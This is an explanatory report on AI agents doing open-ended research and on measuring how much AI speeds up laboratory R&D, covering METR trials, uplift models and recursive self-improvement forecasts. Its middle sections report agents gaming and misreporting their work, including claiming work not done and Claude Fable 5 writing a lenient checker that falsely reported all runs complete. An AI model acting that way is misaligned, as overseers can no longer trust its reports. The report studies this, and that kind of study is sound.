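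The agents therefore had most of the criticism they needed, but did not act on the parts that mattered. The AI reviews contributed to this by listing fatal flaws alongside many minor ones. One review tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this recommendation too much weight. The same tool was one of the two automated reviewers that scored *ScientistTwo*'s papers above accepted conference papers, which is another reason to doubt that result.

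Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote in an aside to his review that it missed the point of his own paper, so he may have preferred his own approach. However, some of the worst faults do not depend on taste, such as treating six failed attempts as proof that something is impossible. The test also required the agents to submit a paper and did not let them report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results.

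A weak scaffold could also be to blame, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little to test its best one properly. It found real data in which the population had changed, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new. This is the study team's own assessment, and they report no score from the original authors for this run. They plan shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

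### Newer models on scientists' questions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more questions, with less direct expert grading. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Each also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if they stopped too early.

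None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they did not match their code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or claimed work the agent had not done.

Strict grading partly explains the zero. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. An agent that met each of 30 independent conditions 84% of the time would meet all of them only about 0.5% of the time. But the agents also missed the scientists' research targets in 83 papers.

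The share of conditions that each agent met is more informative:

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the whole integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |

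The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which also came first. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, found that Claude Opus 5.5 graded models from its own family more leniently. A similar bias might have helped the two OpenAI models here, but it can't explain why Opus 5.5 did so much better than Opus 4.8. The newest models therefore seem better at open-ended work than earlier ones, though none of them produced a paper that met every condition.

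Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no dishonesty in its work, possibly because they looked for attempts to deceive, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted honest mistakes. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments with four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the program that launched them included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completeness checker that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

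Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, much as the TabPFN agent had done. Longer runs by the same agent were no better than shorter ones. This supports the view of Kirgis and colleagues that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults.

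Kirgis and colleagues also mention a similar study in the natural sciences, *Real Science Is Harder than Benchmarks* (2026) by Ahmed and colleagues. Specialised AI systems wrote full research papers, and experts compared them with published originals. The experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to defend a particular approach. But because the originals were public, the systems could have encountered the answers beforehand.

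### Two hundred economics papers

In economics, a team led by David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich has published more than 200 papers written by AI. Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) quotes a researcher on Chinese economic policy who looked through nearly all of them. He thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing. He also thought most of the papers were at the level of a beginning graduate student, and he would have rejected them.

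The researcher's main complaint was that the AI papers often left out checks on their results or included them only as a formality. For example, a paper might estimate the effect of a higher minimum wage by comparing the change in employment in a region that raised it with the change in a region that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if employment in the two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel. A careful economist therefore tests whether employment moved in parallel before the wage rise, and whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions.

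This is the opinion of one unnamed reader, who knew that the papers came from AI and gave no scores. But it covers a large collection rather than a few papers picked by a developer. His remark about topics also shows how much work bulk-produced papers create for readers. If 2% of the topics were worth pursuing, someone would have to go through 200 papers to find about four good topics.

Basic checks can rule out unworkable research questions, but they don't identify the good ones. Guangming Daily also describes a system built by Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, that proposed 79 research questions in 14 runs. For 87% of them, the necessary variables existed, the study design suited the data and the statistical method was feasible. Zhu concluded only that these questions met the formal requirements.

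### Making agents persist

The agents in the shadow evaluations had reasonable ideas but dropped them too soon, so a scaffold that makes agents persist might do better. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) built one by extending Station, a system in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Each agent must commit to a research direction for a minimum period, and a supervising agent lets it switch only in exceptional cases. The agents must also regularly assess whether a human researcher in the field would find their work important.

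Du and Chung gave the agents the main question and experimental set-up from each of three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, but not the findings. They had already divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. Station recovered 62.7% of these items on average, compared with 15.4% for a team of Codex agents and 14.4% to 20.6% for the second version of The AI Scientist.

The enforced persistence seems to explain only part of Station's lead over Codex. On a question about whether an AI trained to solve box-pushing puzzles makes plans, Station recovered 75.8% of the findings with its supervisor and self-assessments, and 57.9% without them. The Codex team recovered 6.1%. Persistence and self-assessment therefore account for about a quarter of the lead, and the rest must come from other differences, such as Station's mix of models from three companies.

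Du and Chung developed the extended system themselves. One of the papers dates from 2025, so the models might have seen it in training. Recovering published findings is easier than writing a good paper, because a system gets credit for each match even if its report contains much that is unimportant. Station did worst, at 41.9%, on the task that gave the agents the most freedom, where they had to train their own models before studying them. Du and Chung write that agents still spend considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that some failures in open-ended research come from the scaffold, which developers can change much faster than the model.

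### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a long mathematical proof can take experts weeks. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether they were correct without expert review. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of this difficulty. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

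This check covers only the statement as typed into Lean. Suppose the problem is whether every non-empty set of a certain kind contains some pattern, and the Lean version leaves out the word "non-empty". An AI could disprove that version by pointing to the empty set. The kernel would accept the disproof, but nobody would have learned anything about the original problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark with safeguards against this. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He also reviewed the Lean statements that Epoch AI had generated by machine for the benchmark; most of the others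 came from an existing library. A program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement and uses only permitted assumptions.

Each AI system had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved 2 of the 68, or 3% (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 10%). The score is low, but each solution would probably have made a good paper if a person had written it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

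In August 2026, OpenAI reported ten results by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that AI generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in those that don't.

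The October release has some outside confirmation. Epoch AI lists every problem in its set that anyone has solved, and by October 29 there were 17, many of them solved by that release. Bloom had chosen the problems in August, so OpenAI did not select them to suit its model. The 17 are a quarter of the set, so OpenAI solved at most that share, and the other 51 problems remained unsolved.

As with papers submitted to conferences, the number of failures matters. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems, but that the company has not disclosed how many. Willison (2026) also complains about this, and puts OpenAI's claimed cost at under $2,000 per result. If the model failed on nine problems at that price for every one it solved, the real cost of a result would be closer to $20,000. Hidden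 failures do less damage here than in peer review, where a weak paper may get in by luck, because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. But forecasters need to know about the failures to predict how likely the next attempt is to succeed, so the fixed-budget benchmark is more useful to them than a collection of successes.

A proof checker also can't measure whether a theorem matters. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank open problems by significance in another of its benchmarks. Mathematicians have responded favourably to the best AI results. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved on the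 result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

### An alignment problem with a score

A machine can also check some AI research, although by measurement rather than proof. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including agents that beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Another is Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, from April 2026, in which agents worked in parallel on an alignment problem.

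The problem is how to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. An agent changes the training method, trains the stronger model and scores its performance, with a higher score indicating a better method. Anthropic reports that, in a limited comparison, the agents got better results than people had.

This shows that at least one piece of alignment research can be turned into a score. But it is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because a method can raise the score without solving the problem the score represents. The weak model stands in for people supervising a much stronger AI, and its mistakes may differ from theirs. Deciding whether the stand-in is close enough takes the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in the shadow evaluations.

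### Why checkable work advances faster

A reliable check lets an AI system succeed by making many attempts, even if most of them fail. A model with a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The proof checker Lean rejects the failed proofs, so nobody has to read them.

Suppose the model writes 100 research papers, two of them good, and an AI reviewer selects among them. If that reviewer made mistakes as often as The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, it would approve about 51 papers, about 49 of them bad. An expert would still have to read about half the papers, which would take a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions partly because grading of this depth takes days.

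A reliable check also helps an agent while it works. When a Lean proof fails, the error message shows where, and the agent can immediately try another route. The TabPFN agent received ten unfavourable reviews, but none identified which decision to reverse. Developers can also train models on attempts that pass a reliable check, which they cannot safely do with attempts that a poor judge approves.

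AI reviewers might become good enough for this purpose. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, which matched the experts' verdicts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good research would require both good and bad papers from the same source.

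### Whether checkable results predict open-ended ones

Many forecasts of rapid progress assume that gains on checkable tasks will spread to the rest of research. One reason to believe this is that an agent that writes correct code and catches its own errors will also do better experiments on open-ended questions. The newer models in the table above also did better on the scientists' conditions. Models are also changing quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most published tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra. On one benchmark of scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, while OpenAI reports 65% for Astra. The shadow evaluations may therefore be weak evidence of what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

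AI companies may also need less open-ended research than academics assume. If they can improve their models mainly by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents could speed up AI development without writing a good NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind.

Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue the other side in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems faster and cheaper, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress overall. They too point out that the slowest parts of the work could limit the speed of the whole, and warn that new bottlenecks may appear once the current ones are gone. For example, few people saw how important high-quality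 training environments would be until models could use them.

Kapoor and Narayanan were known for this position before the study and say that it could have influenced how they designed it. But there is separate evidence that engineering skill alone is not enough. In an earlier test by many of the same researchers, an older Claude model in the same scaffold built and released an iPhone app, so the scaffold was adequate for a long engineering project. In the shadow evaluations, the agents again completed the engineering but lacked the judgement to decide which results were worth having.

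That judgement may improve as fast as mathematical ability has, but this depends largely on whether anyone finds a way to check it. The mathematical results are encouraging because a proof can require an original idea even though a machine can verify it. The benchmark result is good evidence that AI can find new answers, but not that it can choose questions worth answering, because Bloom had already chosen the questions and someone had written each one in Lean.

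Tests that score the same project in both ways could help settle the dispute. In *FrontierPhysics*, a program compares an agent's numerical results with known values, and a separate AI reviewer reads the paper, the code and the record of the work to judge how well the agent did the research. If the two scores rise together over several generations of models, and experts agree with the reviewer, forecasters could reasonably use checkable results to predict open-ended ones. If correctness improves while research quality barely changes, they will need to forecast the two separately.

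## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

An AI agent that can't choose a good question may still save time for a researcher who can. Estimates of how much it helps vary widely. In 2026, estimates for Anthropic alone have ranged from well under 2x to 12x, and much of that variation comes from people measuring different things.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The first quantity is time per task. The speed-up on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If the code for the word-problem experiment takes ten hours to write by hand and eight with an agent, the speed-up is 1.25x. Researchers often report the percentage change instead, which is easy to misread:

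| Reported result | Factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer | 0.84x | 1 / 1.19 |
| Tasks take 20% less time | 1.25x | 1 / 0.80 |
| Tasks take 50% less time | 2x | 1 / 0.50 |
| 50% more output in the same time | 1.5x | 1.50 / 1 |

A "50% gain" can therefore mean 1.5x or 2x. One of Owen's interviewees called a gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. That gain was in productivity, so it means 1.2x to 1.5x.

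Output is how much someone produces in a week, such as lines of code or finished experiments. It can increase by more or less than the speed-up on each task, because people spend their time differently once some tasks take less time.

The value of output is how much the work is worth to the project. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main work, at her old speed. In the other ten, she has an agent build charts and dashboards that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Doing everything without AI would have taken 120 hours instead of 40, so her speed-up is 3x. But if the dashboards are only as useful to her as 20 hours of her main work, her week's output is worth 50 hours of main work instead of 40, or 1.25x as much.

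A field's pace is how quickly its knowledge or best systems improve. It depends partly on computing power, the number of researchers and how much their work overlaps. If AI helps five groups finish the same experiment a month early, each group's output rises, but the field gains only one result.

### Trials with programmers

The best evidence on time per task comes from randomized trials of experienced open-source programmers. METR ran the first from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided which tasks they could do with AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's report on a second trial (2026), but the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

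The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake about their own productivity matters more today, because many later estimates rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (a 1.22x speed-up), with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (1.04x), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

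METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

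A few such tasks can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI, and AI cuts each by 10%. He also has two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 40 hours with it, a speed-up of 2x. If he submits only the first eight, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.11x. But without AI he might never have spent 20 hours on either of the large tasks, in which case AI has given him two extra results of uncertain value but has not saved him 36 hours.

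The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. Across all the data METR released, tasks took 6% less time with AI. They took 12% less when the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 25% less for the developer whom AI seemed to help most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This gave a saving of 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x, which TFD presents only as a rough guide to the possible effect of selection. The missing tasks may be unlike any in the data, since a task cut from 20 hours to two is a saving of 90%.

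Other problems are harder to correct. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they did not know how much time to record. The quality of some developers' work differed depending on whether they used AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

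The pilot compares two AI models, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. The time saved may also exaggerate the difference in results. If people using Opus 4.6 made little progress after the fifth hour, people using Fable 5 could match their final result hours sooner without finishing far ahead. Still, everyone does the same task, so participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the gain from one model to the next is growing.

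### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover work that would be hard to test in a trial. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a speed-up of 3x, but three separate questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. For one of these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have needed to hire to replace them.

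METR expected the figure for speed to be higher than the figure for value, because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, like the dashboards. If so, anyone who treats the 3x as a measure of research progress will overestimate that progress.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew that developers in the earlier trial had misjudged their speed, which may have made their own estimates more accurate or just more cautious. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

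The sample is not representative, either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the rest of the sample included METR's staff and their contacts. People who use AI a lot may have been more willing to fill out a long survey about it.

Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different quantities, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory in 2026, which makes the apparent rise since then less certain. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast for 2027 with what they report that year.

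### From faster coding to more research

Programming is only part of research, so researcher uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's whole output) can be much smaller than the speed-up in coding. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a way to calculate one from the other. He defines a 2x uplift as AI being as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. Doubling researchers' speed is generally worth more than doubling their number, because some steps have to wait for others.

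His model treats research as a combination of code and other work, such as planning, reading and writing. Let c and o be the amounts of code and other work that a researcher produces, each measured relative to what she produced before AI. Her research output is

Y = [β c^ρ + (1 − β) o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. At σ = 0, she needs the two in fixed proportion, while at high values one can largely replace the other. The variables c, o and Y all equal 1 before AI.

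Now suppose AI lets her write g times as much code per hour but doesn't help with anything else. She divides her time again to get as much research done as possible. The best division makes c/o equal to g^σ. Her working hours have not changed, so it must also be true that

β c/g + (1 − β) o = 1.

Solving these two equations and putting the results into the formula for Y gives her uplift, U:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

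For example, a researcher who spent 40% of her time coding (β = 0.4) might now code eight times as fast (g = 8). In a 40-hour week, she used to spend 16 hours on code and 24 on everything else. The same code now takes two hours. If coding and other work must stay in fixed proportion, she finishes the week's research in 26 hours, and her uplift is 40/26 ≈ 1.54x. If σ = 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, which gives 8^0.4 ≈ 2.30x. The table adds two other values of σ.

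| σ | Researcher uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Amount of code, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54x | 8% | 1.5x |
| 0.5 | 1.82x | 19% | 3.8x |
| 1 | 2.30x | 40% | 8x |
| 2 | 3.80x | 84% | 16.8x |

The same eightfold speed-up in coding can therefore multiply her output by anything from 1.54 to 3.80. With fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would multiply it by only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Forecasters need to know how people now divide their time, as well as how fast they code.

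Laboratories can count code more easily than they can measure coding speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This figure measures the amount of code produced (c in the model), not the amount produced per hour (g). Kwa estimates the uplift from c, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. At σ = 1, this gives an uplift of √8 ≈ 2.83x.

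The uplift barely changes with σ. At σ = 0.5, researchers have shifted to other work and spend only 17% of their time coding, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and their uplift is 2.75x. At σ = 2, they spend 83% of their time coding but write only 4.8 times as fast, and their uplift is 2.91x. The differences in coding time and speed nearly cancel because the eightfold increase Anthropic reported happens to be close to e² ≈ 7.4, where the model is least sensitive to σ.

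The time share β matters more. By the formula for σ = 1, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift above 2x only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. Kwa set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very uncertain about it.

He also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. A researcher may accept a plotting script almost unread but check every line of the code for a large training run. With plausible settings, this version gives an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably raised uplift at Anthropic above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. If AI also sped up the other work by 1.3x, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

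The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote more lines for the same tasks, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times the code is equivalent to about 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code by then, and he thinks newer models were not much wordier than older ones.

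Nate Rush, also of METR, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code that does the same thing, and that about half of it might have very little value. This would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, which is an uplift of about 1.6x by Kwa's simplest formula. A reader commenting on Kwa's note suggests a possible reason for the low value, which is that the reader's team can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones only about as often as before.

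Neither METR researcher can settle this by counting lines of code. Anthropic could help by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code is still in use a few months later.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI's best-known measure is the amount of work its agents do. In mid-August 2026, it counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. To get this figure, OpenAI added up the time that all agents in its research organisation were running and divided the total into eight-hour days. That month, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

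This measures what goes into the research. An agent that takes six hours to do a job adds three times as much to the total as one that does it in two. An agent pursuing a bad idea counts as much as one pursuing a good idea. Researchers often run four or more agents at once, and each can start others, so the total can grow quickly while the researchers have time to read less and less of the results. Reading the 3.1 as a speed-up would mean treating every hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of skilled human work.

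OpenAI came closer to measuring independence when it found that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged which of the researchers' tasks had succeeded and estimated how long each would have taken a person. The intervention rate counts a one-line correction the same as an afternoon of debugging, so it doesn't measure how much human time the tasks took. The classifier also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably include much of the open-ended work. Recording the minutes people spend on instructions, corrections and checking would be more useful, because that time could be compared with how long the task would have taken by hand.

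Agents also seem to have removed some delays. OpenAI says researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding advice sessions. These changes save time for the people who used to answer, but they concern troubleshooting, which few people would call the hard part of research.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, but the index does not measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of staff hours and now took none, the same work would take 74% as many hours, so staff could work 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with other tasks, or smaller, since people still spend time supervising it. The index can also rise when staff give Claude extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

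### Anthropic's 2x yardstick

The measure that matters most for risk is the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic uses a doubling as its yardstick. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report it published with the model in April 2026, put acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". It added that the gains were mostly in engineering and not in research judgement. As Kwa points out, this is compatible with an uplift above 2x, because progress also depends on computing power. He cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

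pace = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83x gives a pace of 1.77x. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5x. The exponents are a guess, but the pace rises by less than the uplift as long as faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

By August, Anthropic was much closer to its 2x yardstick. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2x and said it was plausible that it had passed 2x overall. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than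 two". A forecast that depends on whether a company reports passing 2x can therefore fail even when the company privately thinks it may already have passed it.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on November 5. The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. From October 2025, Anthropic's models improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

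METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

That last figure matters because the yardstick counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7x. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving almost twice as fast even if AI has not doubled the company's pace. By Greenblatt's formula, a pace of 1.7x corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.6x, close to the estimate Kwa reached from code counts. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since both calculations rest on guesses and use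 data from several months apart.

Staff estimates are far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported half that uplift with Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12x uplift would give a pace of about 3.9x, well above METR's interval. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

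METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4x when the data include every developer's models. One possible explanation is that scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

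The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check. The agents in the shadow evaluations were already good at such tasks but failed at choosing what was worth publishing. A lab could double its rate of progress on benchmarks while its models improved much more slowly at research judgement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding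 up the company's research.

An outside judgement based on secret data is still better evidence than the company's own claim. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic, concluding in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

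### Whether the gains compound

A laboratory that permanently doubles its speed will make two years' progress, at its old pace, every year. If the better AI it builds speeds it up further, the gains compound, and progress could soon exceed any forecast based on the current pace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed recent advances mainly to recursive self-improvement in his September essay, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defined the term as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But METR worries about what comes next, and Anthropic's researchers described signs that AI might soon make such contributions.

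METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the following twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms, and found no significant bottleneck. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's projection depends on a few months of data, during which Claude took over the tasks that were easiest to delegate.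 The remaining tasks are probably harder, so the trend may slow.

Under Kwa's formula, if coding and other work must stay in fixed proportion (σ = 0), the researcher who spends 40% of her time coding gets 1.54x from an eightfold coding speed-up, and faster coding alone can never take her past 1.67x. If σ is 1, every further doubling of coding speed multiplies her output by 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32, so the gains can continue. They can also continue at σ = 0 if AI becomes good at the other work, including choosing which experiments to run. Compounding through better software therefore requires either that extra code can replace judgement or that AI acquires judgement, and the disagreement is about whether either will happen.

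The code counts are some evidence that research doesn't require coding and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, they could have usefully merged at most twice as much code as before, however fast they wrote it. They merged eight times as much, so fixed proportions could hold only if much of the extra code were wordy or nearly worthless.

Computing power is growing whether or not AI helps with research. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year. Progress could therefore speed up for several years, at least until easy improvements run out, even if researcher uplift stopped rising. This would look like compounding gains from AI but would come from buying more chips.

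Forecasts of slow gains have done badly so far. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But larger gains than expected don't show that each gain speeds up the next. METR thinks other causes played a large role in the jump in late 2025, and a single jump followed by steady growth would fit much of the evidence.

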